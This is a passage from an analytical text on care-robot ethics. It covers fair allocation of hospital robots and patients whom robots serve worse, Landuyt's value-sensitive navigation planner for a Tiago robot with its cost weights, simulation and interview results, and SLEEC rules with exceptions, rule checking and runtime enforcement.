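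Hospitals also have to share out the robots themselves. ChristianaCare's *Charting Nurse Led Innovation* describes a three-year pilot, led by nurses from the start, that deployed three robots across more than 80 inpatient units. With one robot for about 27 units, the hospital faced a larger version of the choice between A and B.

Cleaners and porters may bear more of the burden of making way for robots than managers or nurses notice. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026) studied delivery robots on city streets and interviewed people it calls "involuntary contributors", including sanitation workers and couriers who regularly shared space with them. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) also observed pedestrians stepping aside for the robots. Hospitals differ from streets, but a cleaner who works in one corridor all day might move her trolley for a robot 40 times, while a visitor steps aside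 once.

A rule that makes the robot give way to everyone would spare the cleaner, but on a crowded ward the robot might then hardly move, and patients would wait longer for their medicine. A rule that makes it ask everyone to let it pass would delay a porter by about a second, but the man with the new hip might have to let go of the rail.

### Patients whom a robot serves worse

A robot that follows a fair queue can also fail patients who cannot communicate with it or whom its sensors don't register properly. A stroke can slur a patient's speech so that voice recognition misses words. A deaf patient won't hear a spoken warning, and a patient who speaks only Somali won't understand one in English. Moxi's speaker is in its face, which is about level with a standing adult's but well above someone in a wheelchair. A camera system trained mostly on light-skinned people may detect darker-skinned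 people less reliably.

Average performance can hide such failures. Suppose 100 patients make the same number of spoken requests. The robot correctly interprets 98% of requests from 90 of the patients and 68% from the other ten, who have speech difficulties. Its overall success rate is 95%, but over ten requests, a patient with speech difficulties can expect 3.2 failures, compared with 0.2 for the other patients.

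These errors then affect the queue. If a woman needs four attempts over six minutes before the robot understands her, it may record her request as arriving only at the fourth. Under first come, first served, someone who asked five minutes after her first attempt would go ahead of her, and the order would look correct in the log.

How often this happens on wards is uncertain. Some caregivers surveyed by Londoño and colleagues worried about biased algorithms, as Doore and Yockey do, but neither work measures how well a robot performs for different groups of patients. Such measurements from working wards seem scarce, even in 2025 and 2026. The mechanisms are plausible enough to justify testing for them, but there is not yet enough evidence to estimate the harm.

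A small pilot could easily miss the problem. If a robot fails one in five wheelchair users and the pilot includes only three wheelchair users, there is a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) that it will fail none of them. The hospital would need to recruit more wheelchair users than an ordinary sample would contain. It could also apply the max-min idea by judging the robot on its success rate for the worst-served group instead of its average.

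Some remedies are simple, such as a lower screen, picture cards or a written message in the patient's own language. Nurses could also make requests for patients the robot doesn't understand, but those patients would then depend on a nurse having time, while everyone else could call the robot directly. Patient C might be able to call it with a switch she presses with her cheek. She would then have an urgency score and a waiting time like the others, and staff would have to decide whether she should go ahead of B.

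## From a value to a line of code: a corridor robot worked through

A switch that Patient C can press with her cheek is a design requirement, something specific that engineers have to build. The reason for it is a norm, that every patient should be able to call the robot, and the reason for the norm is a value, that a hospital ought to be just. In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel arranges these in a value hierarchy, with values at the top and design requirements at the bottom. Landuyt used such a hierarchy to develop navigation software for Tiago, the wheeled robot from the Delft project, and the thesis includes enough of the code to trace care values to particular numbers in it.

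### How the layers connect

*Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, a paper on care robots for older people, describes how values, norms and design requirements connect. A value is worth promoting for its own sake, a norm prescribes or restricts action, and a design requirement is a specific criterion that the product should meet. The designer translates values into norms, and norms into design requirements, by making each more specific to a particular setting. A value justifies the norms that serve it, and a norm justifies the requirements that serve it.

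Delft Design for Values (2018) recalls one of van de Poel's examples, the design of chicken housing. To turn animal welfare into something that can be built, a designer can decide that hens need room to move and then specify a minimum floor area for each bird.

Each step down from the value is a judgement about what the value requires in that place, not a deduction. An engineer who chose 80 centimetres of clearance instead of half a metre would have made no logical mistake. Van de Poel therefore expects each norm to be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together to be enough. The second condition is easier to miss, because every requirement on a list can be sensible while the list leaves out something important.

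Slides on van de Poel's method from KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, also separate specification from the earlier stage of conceptualisation, clarifying what a value means in general. Landuyt's nurses and engineers already disagreed at that earlier stage. If an engineer writes "responsiveness" at the top of a hierarchy and means that the robot clicks when someone presses a button, every step below may be sound, but the nurse will still get a robot that responds with a click. Writing the steps down lets her see where her meaning was lost and object at that point.

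### Three translations for a robotic porter

Landuyt calls this version a "prospective" value hierarchy because the team fills it in before choosing any software. It contains three translations:

| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Legible motion | The robot's movements must show where it intends to go, for example by turning before it drives |
| Attentiveness | Give people priority over objects | The weights in the cost function must vary with the robot's distance from people |
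| Justice | Share burdens fairly | Engineers must be able to adjust the robot's behaviour to each site |

Responsibility was one of the six values in the interviews, but it has no row here. Landuyt kept only the three values that had most in common across the interviews and caused the sharpest disagreement between nurses and engineers, leaving out competence and reciprocity as well. As a result, none of the requirements covers whom the robot should alert if it gets stuck or finds a patient on the floor. Such a rule may not belong in navigation software, but a team working only from this hierarchy would have no prompt to put it elsewhere.

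Legible motion lets an onlooker tell what the robot is about to do. It differs slightly from predictable motion, which matches what the onlooker already expected. A robot that always drives straight down the middle of a corridor is predictable, while one that moves early towards the left wall is legible, because an approaching patient can see which side it will take.

Legible motion partly serves responsiveness, because a patient who can tell what the robot is about to do can respond to it. But Tronto's version of the value requires the carer to watch how the patient reacts and adjust, and legible motion only informs the patient. The robot could signal a left turn perfectly and keep driving while the patient shook his head. Legible motion is therefore an appropriate norm but not a sufficient one under van de Poel's two conditions.

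For attentiveness, Landuyt reasons that noticing, in engineering terms, means giving some data priority over others. This is the weighting of people above furniture described earlier, and it has the same limits.

The translation of justice corrects the engineers' tendency to equate justice with a standard solution. But adjustable settings are fair only if somebody adjusts them fairly, and a manager could use them to make the robot push past everyone. The justice row also differs between the thesis's main text and its appendix. In the main text, the norm is a fair distribution of burdens, while in the appendix it is "contextual calibration" and the requirement is a separate set of parameters for each type of site. An engineer working from the appendix would find nothing under "justice" about who carries the burden.

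### Choosing among 250 paths

Most of the robot's navigation would normally come from Nav2, a free software package that many robotics companies use. Its default short-range steering method picks a speed the robot can reach at that moment and that makes progress without a collision. When a person blocks the way, the robot may stop, rotate on the spot or freeze. Landuyt rejected this method because it does not plan far enough ahead to signal anything.

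The replacement uses social momentum, a method that the roboticist Christoforos Mavrogiannis and colleagues developed to make a robot's choice of passing side clear. Landuyt adapted existing code to run it on Tiago. The planner works in a short cycle:

1. It generates 250 candidate paths, each covering the next three seconds in 15 steps of 0.2 seconds.
2. It calculates a cost for each path.
3. The robot starts to follow the movement that the low-cost paths favour.
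4. After 0.05 seconds, the planner starts again from the new positions of the robot and the people.

The planner therefore scores about 5,000 paths a second and uses only the first moment of any plan. The cost of each path, *J*, is a weighted sum:

*J* = *w*_goal · *C*_goal + *w*_safe · *C*_obs + *w*_social · *C*_momentum

*C*_goal covers progress towards the destination, *C*_obs covers obstacles, and *C*_momentum covers how the robot passes people. Each weight *w* sets how strongly its term counts.

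The momentum term is easiest to picture as the turning of an imaginary stick that joins the robot to an approaching patient and pivots at its midpoint. Seen from above, the stick turns anticlockwise if both keep to their right and clockwise if both keep to their left. The direction determines whether the momentum is positive or negative, so the sign shows the passing side. The size of the momentum grows with their speeds and with the sideways gap between their paths.

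If the robot starts to pass on one side and then changes to the other, the sign flips and the cost goes up. This is meant to keep the robot and an oncoming person from repeatedly moving to the same side, as two people sometimes do in a corridor. A robot that commits early to one side should be easier for people to predict.

Landuyt also made the robot less agile. Tiago can slide sideways without turning, which is efficient but removes a cue that people use to guess where somebody is going. With the new planner, it turns as it changes direction, like a person, and moves at no more than 0.4 metres per second. The reasoning is plausible, but the thesis includes no measurement of whether onlookers could then predict the robot's movements better. The interview script for the later evaluation included a question about whether people knew where the robot was going before it moved, which would have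 been a direct test. The published results include people's preferences and some of their comments, but no count of their answers to that question.

### Eleven, ten and two

On paper, the weights in the cost function look like settings that a team could discuss and change. When Landuyt audited the inherited code, they turned out to be fixed numbers inside the calculation:

- For each step in which the robot keeps to the same passing side, the cost changes by −11 times the size of the momentum. Since the planner looks for low costs, this is a reward.
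- For each step in which the robot switches sides, the cost rises by 10.
- The goal term has a weight of 2.

Anyone who wanted to change the numbers that governed how the robot passed people had to edit the source code. Landuyt had made other settings, such as a safety threshold, adjustable from the command line, because each change had previously required a restart of about four minutes. The robot therefore met the requirement derived from justice for some settings, but not for those that governed passing.

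This is good evidence for the thesis's main argument about how values get lost. The code already set the balance between a patient's comfort and a punctual delivery before any nurse joined the discussion, and normal installation would not have drawn attention to it. Inherited code creates much the same problem as outsourced technology. *A robot with human values* (2025), a study of agricultural and food robotics, found that value-sensitive design becomes less effective when a team outsources technology.

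Landuyt goes further and concludes from the ratio of 11 to 2 that the robot values politeness 5.5 times as highly as efficiency. This does not follow because the two constants multiply quantities in different units, just as a recipe with 11 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of flour does not contain 5.5 times as much salt as flour.

A worked example shows how much the balance can vary. Suppose the robot drives at 0.4 metres per second and a patient walks towards it at 0.6, both going straight, and the software measures momentum around the midpoint between them. The momentum is then half the sideways gap multiplied by their combined speed of 1 metre per second. A path of 15 positions has 14 steps. The published lines of code do not define the goal cost, so the example assumes it is the distance in metres from the end of the path to the destination, here 4.

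| Sideways gap | Momentum | Momentum term (−11 × momentum × 14) | Goal term (2 × 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 0.3 | −46 | 8 |
| 6 cm | 0.03 | −4.6 | 8 |

The momentum term is almost six times the size of the goal term with the wide gap, and little more than half its size with the narrow gap. The first ratio is close to 5.5 only by coincidence, and it would halve if the destination were 8 metres away.

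The planner also compares paths, so only the differences between them affect its choice. At 0.4 metres per second, the robot can get at most 1.2 metres closer to its destination in three seconds. Driving straight towards it instead of standing still therefore saves at most 2.4 points, while a gap 6 centimetres wider is worth 4.6 points. Under these assumptions, Landuyt is right that the robot will give up progress to pass clearly on one side, and the imbalance could be much greater than 5.5 to 1. The two aims do not always compete, though, because driving faster also increases the momentum.

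The same formula gives fixed obstacles, such as walls, a weight of 5 and moving ones, such as people, a weight of 1. If we read these constants directly as priorities, as in the reasoning that produced 5.5, the robot would give a wall five times the priority of a patient, the opposite of the attentiveness requirement. Whether it does so depends on how the software calculates the two obstacle costs.

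Another weakness is that the penalty for switching sides is fixed at 10, while the reward for staying on one side grows with the momentum. Each step at the wide gap earns 3.3 points, so a path that switches sides once and then spends four steps there would score better than one that never switches but stays at the narrow gap. This may seldom happen, because the robot needs time to move sideways, but the formula can in principle reward the hesitation it is meant to prevent.

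An engineer could run the same corridor many times with different constants and record how late the robot arrives and how often it changes sides. This would show the actual trade-off between the two. A nurse has no basis for choosing between 11 and 6, but she could choose between a robot that arrives ten seconds later and one that sometimes changes sides in front of a patient.

### What the simulated robot did

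Landuyt compared the two planners in a simulated corridor. The simulator's animated people appeared on the screen, but the robot's laser scanner could not detect them, so Landuyt wrote a program that read each person's exact position from the simulator 100 times a second and passed it to the planner.

Without this repair, the planner would have had no people to take into account, but the repair also meant that the robot never had to detect people itself. The real Tiago's main scanner sweeps a flat plane about 20 centimetres above the floor, where it would meet shins, wheels and the legs of walking frames. The published configuration also has the planner track two people, which is few for a busy corridor.

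The measurements favour different planners:

| Measure | Standard planner | Social planner |
|---|---|---|
| Median jerk | About 12–14 m/s³ in the two everyday scenarios | About 3–4 m/s³ |
| Median path ratio in the narrow scenario | About 1.2 | About 1.5 |
| Closest distance to a person | Generally larger in the busy hallway | Frequently less than 0.45 m |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Bus passengers feel it when the driver brakes suddenly. Landuyt set 5 m/s³ as the limit for comfortable movement. The social planner stayed within it, and the standard planner clearly exceeded it. Part of the difference may come from the low speed limit, since a slow robot has less speed to gain or lose. The thesis is also unclear about which value this number represents. An early chapter uses smoothness to express responsiveness, while an appendix links it to attentiveness and trust.

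The path ratio is the distance driven divided by the straight-line distance. For a destination 10 metres away, the social planner would drive about 15 metres and the standard one about 12. Some of the extra distance comes from making room for people, but some has a technical cause, which Landuyt acknowledges. Nav2 plans a whole route around walls and dead ends, whereas the social planner uses only its immediate surroundings and did not reliably combine making room for people with avoiding walls.

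The most surprising result is that the planner Landuyt chose for the sake of attentiveness and responsiveness frequently entered people's intimate zone. The anthropologist Edward Hall used this term for the first 45 centimetres or so around a person, which people normally reserve for those they are close to. The momentum term directly rewards keeping to one side, but not keeping a distance.

The thesis's measure of politeness has the same flaw. It plots the robot's speed against its distance from the nearest person and classes the behaviour as polite if the robot slows by more than 0.1 metres per second for each metre it comes closer. A robot that slowed enough would therefore count as polite even if it passed 40 centimetres from a patient's hip, while one that kept two metres from everyone at a steady speed would count as rude.

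The simulation put the social planner at a disadvantage, because the simulated people followed fixed tracks and kept walking even when they were about to hit the robot. Legible motion works by letting people adjust, so testing it with people who cannot adjust removes most of its benefit. A real porter would have seen the robot drift to the left and moved over, which might have widened many of the gaps. But the man with the new hip may be no more able to step aside than the simulated people were. For patients like him, the simulation may be closer to reality than Landuyt suggests, and the close passes matter more.

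### What people preferred

For the final phase, Landuyt showed the two planners to 20 people: seven care workers, four support staff, three managers, three robotics engineers, a doctor, and two people who were users or represented them. The published script, written for healthcare workers, has them watch pairs of short videos on a tablet. Each pair shows both planners in one of three scenarios:

- **Busy hallway:** nurses, visitors and a wheelchair user pass in both directions at a peak hour.
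- **Narrow pass:** a wheelchair user and a pedestrian approach while another person walks beside the robot.
- **Emergency:** a nurse rushes towards the robot from the front while somebody else catches up from behind.

The interviewer asked participants how their bodies would react next to the robot and what attitude the robot would have if it were a colleague. After each pair, participants chose the style they would install permanently.

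According to Landuyt, hospital participants strongly preferred the standard planner in the two everyday scenarios. They associated competence with predictability and keeping to a lane, and often found the social planner's yielding erratic or inefficient. Care-home participants preferred the social planner. They saw its active swerve as attention to residents who might not be able to react, and the standard planner's stopping and waiting as a lack of reciprocity. In the emergency, both groups preferred the social planner because it cleared the way.

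An appendix to the thesis lists individual choices for 16 of the 20 participants. Sorted by site, they give a different picture:

| Site | Busy hallway | Narrow pass | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital (6 people) | 5 standard, 1 social | 5 standard, 1 social | 1 standard, 5 social |
| Care home (7 people) | 4 standard, 3 social | 6 standard, 1 social | 1 standard, 6 social |
| Clinic or disability care (3 people) | 3 standard | 3 standard | 3 social |

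The hospital choices match what Landuyt reports, but the care-home choices do not. Most care-home participants also chose the standard planner in both everyday scenarios. The four missing participants cannot fully explain the difference. Even if all four came from the care home and chose the social planner every time, the standard planner would still lead six to five in the narrow pass.

In the busy hallway, care-home participants favoured the social planner somewhat more than hospital participants did, but the two groups had only 13 people between them, and four chose it. If the site made no difference, at least three of those four would still come from the care home about a third of the time.

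The claim that the same behaviour is safe in a hospital and rude in a care home therefore depends on participants' comments, because their recorded choices do not show it. The comments may well be genuine, since someone can find a robot rude and still prefer it to one that swerves. But they support building two different robots much less strongly than a clear split in the choices would have.

Of the 16 people listed, two preferred the social planner in the narrow pass and 14 preferred it in the emergency. This reversal supports Landuyt's broader argument that no single setting suits every occasion. It also suggests that what is happening in the corridor may matter more than the kind of institution it is in.

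The everyday preference for the standard planner has several possible explanations. People may have disliked the social planner's yielding or the way it handled walls, which is unrelated to its values. The script also asks about hospital hallways and a peak-hour shift. Landuyt adapted the wording for engineers and managers, but care-home staff who heard this version may have been judging a workplace different from their own.

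Alternatively, people may have found the standard planner's motion easier to interpret. Landuyt had rejected that planner because its motion was not legible, but a robot that holds a straight line leaves little to interpret, while an early curve helps only an onlooker who recognises it as a signal. If so, the hospital participants who praised predictability wanted much the same thing that the norm in the hierarchy requires, and they found it in the standard planner.

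### Guidelines for two kinds of corridor

Landuyt turned the evaluation into two sets of guidelines for the next version of the robot:

| | Hospital | Care home |
|---|---|---|
| Main value | Competence | Attentiveness |
| Speed | Constant, averaging more than 0.8 m/s | Slowing near people, and stopping in preference to steering around them |
| Right of way | The robot holds its line and expects people to adapt | The robot yields or stops and assumes people cannot adapt |
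| Safety margin | Small | Large |

The safety margin is the extra space that navigation software adds around each obstacle before it plans a path. The thesis contradicts itself on how large this margin should be. The table of guidelines gives hospitals a small margin, so that the robot can pass close to obstacles and stay in its lane, but a list on the next page gives hospitals a large margin and care homes a small one. A second table, in the appendix, matches the first, so the list is probably the mistake. An engineer who worked from the list would configure both robots the wrong way round.

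The guidelines also fit poorly with the rest of the project. Under them, a hospital robot should average more than 0.8 metres per second, twice the limit that Landuyt built into the social planner for legibility. A care-home robot should stop rather than steer around people, although care-home participants reportedly found it cold when the robot stopped and waited. Competence, the main value for hospitals, never went through the hierarchy.

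Neither column covers emergencies, the one scenario in which the two sites clearly agreed. A hospital robot that followed its guideline would stay on its path as the nurse came running, even though five of the six hospital participants chose the planner that moved out of her way. The rule that people must adapt could also endanger patients who cannot adapt.

The two columns exist because engineers were required to build adjustable settings for the sake of justice, meaning a fair distribution of burdens. Traced back up the hierarchy to that value, the hospital guideline fails because it leaves the work of avoiding a collision to whoever is in the corridor, including a man holding a rail two days after an operation. Only a few of the people who chose the standard planner were patients or could speak for them, and the published list includes one patient, who lived in a care home.

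Landuyt also suggests giving staff a control, such as a slider between urgency and comfort, that changes the weights while the robot is running. A nurse could make the corridor calmer when patients are practising their walking and clear it faster when a colleague needs to get through. But the middle of the slider would not mean that urgency and comfort counted equally, for the same reason that weights of 11 and 2 do not make politeness 5.5 times as important as progress. The nurse would have to watch the robot pass people in that corridor to learn what a setting does.

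## Rules with exceptions: writing norms that a robot can check

A nurse can object to a norm written in words, but she cannot tell from a weight of 11 in a cost function how a robot will treat her patients. Early attempts to give robots written norms used deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015) took up an older example with two hospital robots, one of which can end a patient's life support while the other can delay pain medication. It compared four ethical codes. Code J obliges the first robot to end life support, and code J* also obliges the second to delay the medication. Code O forbids the delay, and code O* also forbids ending life support. A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, took about 2.6 seconds to show that O* guarantees the outcome the researchers had ranked best,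 in which life support continues and the medication is on time. Code O does not guarantee it, because it leaves the first robot free to end life support. The proof is sound, but the codes have no exceptions. A nurse may rightly hold back an opioid because the patient is breathing too slowly, but a robot that did the same would violate O*.

### From principles to rules

SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules include their exceptions. Each rule has the form "when, then, unless". When an event happens, the robot responds in a set way unless a stated condition holds. Researchers call that condition a defeater because it defeats the reason for the response.

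Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, propose five stages for getting from a principle to a rule:

1. Identify the high-level principles that matter for the robot's task, such as privacy or dignity.
2. Match each principle, often through a proxy, with something the robot can do, and write a preliminary rule.
3. Look for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns that the rule raises.
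4. Find conflicts among these concerns and resolve them where possible.
5. Label the concerns, assess their impact and extend the preliminary rule, usually by adding exceptions.

Their main example is a robot that helps people get dressed, but they also show how many rules a single principle can produce. In adult care, dignity can mean addressing a professor or a rabbi by title, letting someone make her own tea, helping with religious vestments, or leaving doors open so that people can move about easily. On a ward, an open door that helps one patient move about might expose another who is washing. The fourth stage should bring out conflicts like this.

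Townsend and colleagues write that applying a principle "always involves judgement". They want empathy in the people who design and program the robot, and do not expect to build it into the robot itself. An "empathetic" rule therefore records what somebody imagined a patient would need, usually before the robot was used with any patients.

### The curtain rule

Several later papers use the same example, a robot in a nursing home that can open and close curtains. In plain words, its rule is:

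- When the patient asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
- unless she is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and tells her why,
- unless she is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate this into logic with six symbols. Three describe what the robot senses: the patient has asked (*a*), she is dressed (*d*), and she is highly distressed (*h*). The others describe its obligations: to open the curtains (*o*), not to open them (*n*), and to say why (*s*). With ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and → for "if, then", the rule becomes:

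(*a* ∧ *d* → *o*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ ¬*h* → *n* ∧ *s*) ∧ (*a* ∧ ¬*d* ∧ *h* → *o*)

A patient who asks can be in any of four states, and exactly one bracket applies to each:

| State of the patient | Bracket that applies | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|
| Dressed, not highly distressed | First | Open the curtains |
| Dressed, highly distressed | First | Open the curtains |
| Undressed, not highly distressed | Second | Leave them closed and say why |
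| Undressed, highly distressed | Third | Open the curtains |

A nurse might well object to the last row. If an undressed patient were panicking behind closed curtains, many nurses would cover her with a blanket before opening them. The robot cannot do this because its list of actions doesn't include covering a patient. The third row is also open to question, because the robot refuses an undressed patient who calmly asks for daylight but obeys her once she becomes upset enough.

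### What "unless" leaves open

The translation also exposed an ambiguity in the word "unless". Troquard and colleagues give the example of Ana, who attends a meeting unless she is in Rome. Listeners tend to conclude that Ana will miss the meeting if she is in Rome, but the sentence does not commit the speaker to that, since Ana might join remotely. Similarly, "open the curtains unless the patient is undressed" specifies only what the robot does when the patient is dressed. The full curtain rule needs its "in which case" clauses to cover the other cases.

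*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a shorter version without those clauses: "when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed". In the notation's logic, the exception only cancels the obligation to open the curtains, so a robot that opened them while the patient was undressed would not break the rule. Almost any nurse would read the rule as forbidding this. The result is a small semantic gap in a notation that its designers kept close to ordinary language so that people without technical training could use it.

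### Checking a set of rules

A nurse can check one rule by reading it, but problems often arise between rules that different people wrote. Feng and colleagues developed a program that looks for four kinds. Apart from the short curtain rule, the examples here are invented:

| Problem | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In some situation, the robot cannot obey all the rules | One rule requires open curtains within five minutes, another keeps them closed for ten |
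| Redundancy | Obeying the other rules already ensures that the robot obeys this one | "Within ten minutes" makes "within thirty minutes" unnecessary |
| Insufficiency | The rules allow something that people wanted to prevent | The short curtain rule lets the robot expose an undressed patient |
| Over-restrictiveness | The rules rule out something the robot is there to do | A ban on entering rooms where patients are asleep stops night-time medicine |

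The program translates the rules into logic and passes them to a satisfiability checker, software that determines whether a set of statements can all be true in some course of events. To find conflicts, the program checks whether the robot could obey every rule in a situation where they all apply. If not, the checker produces a proof, which the program uses to identify the rules responsible. It then presents the diagnosis in the language of the rules so that a lawyer or a nurse can follow it. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that combines these checks in a single editor and distinguishes two kinds of conflict, making five checks in all.

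The program can find conflicts and redundancies from the rules alone. Before it can find the other two problems, somebody must list the behaviour the rules should prevent and the functions they must leave possible. For example, the program will report that the short curtain rule is insufficient only if somebody has entered "curtains open while the patient is undressed" as a concern.

Feng and colleagues tried the program in nine case studies, which ranged from care robots to drones that detect tree disease. Teams that included ethicists, lawyers, psychologists and engineers used it on 233 rules and dealt with 62 problems, about one for every four rules. Careful experts evidently make such mistakes often enough to justify the check. The count excludes any concerns the teams never thought to list.

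### ALMI and the person on the floor

ALMI, an assistive robot for the home, provides a worked example of the whole process. It uses a Tiago, like the Delft porter, and supports someone with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The project's researchers chose two tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona: helping to cook a simple pasta dish, and calling for emergency support after a fall or a fire. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, use ALMI to illustrate five stages:

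1. **Capabilities.** The team lists what the robot can detect and do. A camera that can detect a fall also raises questions of privacy, and the duty to help someone who has fallen means that the robot needs a way to call for help.
2. **Elicitation.** Stakeholders turn principles into rules through proxies. For ALMI, the user's assent to a call is the proxy for her autonomy.
3. **Checking.** Software looks for conflicts and the other problems in the table above.
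4. **Implementation.** Engineers connect each term in the rules to sensor readings and actions. They train the robot on examples of obeying and breaking the rules, and add guardrails, software that constrains its actions while it runs.
5. **Verification.** A tool checks whether a model of the robot's design obeys the rules.

The team can return to an earlier stage at any point. If that does not help, the project stops. Calinescu and colleagues consider this a good outcome because it keeps a robot that would violate people's norms out of use.

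Two of ALMI's first rules concern emergencies. If a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call for support within two minutes. If it detects someone on the floor, it must call within four minutes if the person assents. If the person does not assent, it must not call for four minutes. Each rule seems reasonable alone, but the two can conflict. If the user falls and does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the fire rule requires a call by the third minute while the fall rule forbids one until the fourth.

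Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban from four minutes to one. The robot can then wait out the ban and still report the fire in time, though the ban may delay the call by up to a minute. The change also weakens the protection for the user's autonomy, because the robot may now call against her wishes after one minute even when there is no fire. The team could instead have kept the four-minute ban and let a smoke alarm cancel it. The checker shows that the two rules conflict as written, but people still have to choose how to fix them.

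The second problem was more dangerous. An unconscious user cannot assent to a call, so under the original rule the robot would have treated her silence as a refusal and left her on the floor without calling anyone. The checker reported the rule as over-restrictive because it prevented a call that the robot's purpose required. The corrected rule bans the call only if the user is both responsive and unwilling. The robot therefore needs a new way to tell whether she is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether she answers.

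This is the best evidence in the paper that formal checking can protect a patient, because the mistake is easy to make and hard to notice in a rule about respecting people's wishes. Calinescu and colleagues repeat the mistake when they describe the guardrail for the corrected rule. They leave out the condition about responsiveness, so a robot built from that description would again fail to call for help when a person is unconscious.

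The verification stage is meant to catch design faults. In the example, engineers had accidentally given priority to finishing the current task. The tool found a sequence of events in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the errand and two more to get her assent and call, which is a minute over the limit.

However, assent is only a proxy for autonomy. A woman with a broken hip might answer "I'm fine, don't fuss" because she is embarrassed or confused. She is responsive and has not assented, so the rule would require the robot to wait. A nurse who heard the same words would probably still look at the hip.

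### Enforcing rules while the robot runs

A robot can also consult its rules during operation. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built software for this and wrote nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre, where it would guide patients with diabetes through their exercises and meals. The software works in three steps:

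1. A monitor turns sensor readings into the conditions that the rules mention. For example, "too warm" means 26°C or more.
2. An enforcer evaluates the rules and works out what the robot is obliged to do.
3. An executor turns each obligation into tasks, which replace whatever the robot had planned.

They generated 750 test cases with random combinations of conditions and compared the software's output with the obligations the rules prescribed. The two matched every time, and the robot received its instructions after 76 milliseconds on average. Speed could be a problem with more rules, because reasoning about SLEEC rules is computationally hard in the worst case, as Troquard and colleagues prove. In 5,500 further tests with artificial rule sets, the processing time of the component that evaluates the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. It still averaged only 15 milliseconds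 for sets about as large as the biggest one the researchers took from earlier work for comparison.

The researchers simulated what the robot perceived so that errors in perception would not affect the results. They also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, ARI, although that prototype did not yet handle the time limits in the rules. The tests are therefore strong evidence that the software does what the rules require, but they do not show whether a robot on a ward would recognise the conditions in the rules.

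They could not reveal a mistake in the rules either, because the expected answers came from the same rules. One of the nine covers a patient who is not ready at mealtime. The robot reminds her to eat unless she is asleep, in which case it gently wakes her and alerts a nurse if that fails. If she is in REM sleep, it lets her sleep and informs a nurse. Under the last exception, if she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), the robot alerts a nurse.

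De Sanctis and colleagues follow Troquard and colleagues in counting an exception only if every earlier exception in the rule also holds. Under this interpretation, the robot sends the hypoglycaemia alert only if the patient is asleep and in REM. An awake patient at the same risk gets a reminder to eat. Calinescu and colleagues let the last exception that holds decide, so their robot would alert a nurse in both cases. The curtain rule gives the same results under either interpretation, which may be why the difference is easy to miss.

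The patient who is awake might still get help, because the robot in this scenario also monitors glucose trends and can alert staff to anomalies outside the rules. De Sanctis and colleagues explain that they ordered the exceptions in a similar rule about exercise to avoid interrupting sessions unnecessarily, and they want the robot's ordinary program to handle severe physical problems. But they give no such explanation for the mealtime rule, and few nurses would guess from its wording that the alert depends on the stage of sleep.

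Under another published rule, the robot asks permission to keep a door open only if it has already asked. Deleting one "not" would fix the rule. If the program contained the same wording, it would still have passed all 750 tests.

Four experts, all computing academics who had published on SLEEC rules, reviewed the rules in interviews, suggested changes, and then found them generally correct. They discussed, for instance, whether a clause about consent to sharing data reflects autonomy or a legal requirement. A rehabilitation nurse would have been more likely to ask what happens to the diabetic patient who is awake.

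### A number for "highly distressed"

To apply the curtain rule, someone must also decide when a patient counts as undressed or highly distressed. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) replaces "unless" with a plainer chain of "if" and "else", then defines both terms with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

To define "dressed", the patient gives each kind of garment a value and sets a threshold for the total. In the paper's example, a T-shirt is worth 0.4, trousers 0.5, a nightgown 0.8 and socks 0.1, and the threshold is 0.8. Someone in a T-shirt and trousers scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, while someone in a T-shirt and socks does not. This is a promising way to narrow the semantic gap, because the patient supplies the meaning. But it still depends on the garment categories, so a hospital gown that is open at the back would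 presumably score the same as a nightgown.

The patient has no such say in the definition of distress. The software calculates it from her age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature:

1. It converts each measurement into degrees of membership in categories. A heart rate might be 0.7 medium and 0.3 high.
2. It applies a rule to each combination of categories. One such rule gives high distress to someone who is old and has high blood pressure, a high heart rate and a high temperature. Low distress counts as 0.2, medium as 0.5 and high as 0.8.
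3. It gives each rule a weight, *w*, equal to the lowest of the four degrees that the rule uses.
4. It takes the weighted average of the rules' distress values, *D*.

The final score is:

*D*\* = Σ(*Dᵢ* × *wᵢ*) / Σ*wᵢ*

If the score is above 0.6, the robot classifies the patient as highly distressed and opens the curtains even if she is undressed. Four measurements with three categories each give 81 combinations, so somebody has to decide how distressed a patient is in each.

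Assadi and Inverardi test the method on one worked example, with a score of 0.635, and conclude that the robot should open the curtains. They report no test with patients. They justify the threshold of 0.6 by saying that high distress dominates above it, which they judge from overlapping areas in a diagram. But under their formula, high distress outweighs medium distress only above 0.65. If medium rules have a total weight of 0.55 and high rules 0.45, the score is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.635, so medium distress still has the greater weight. This small difference in the threshold determines whether the robot exposes an undressed patient.

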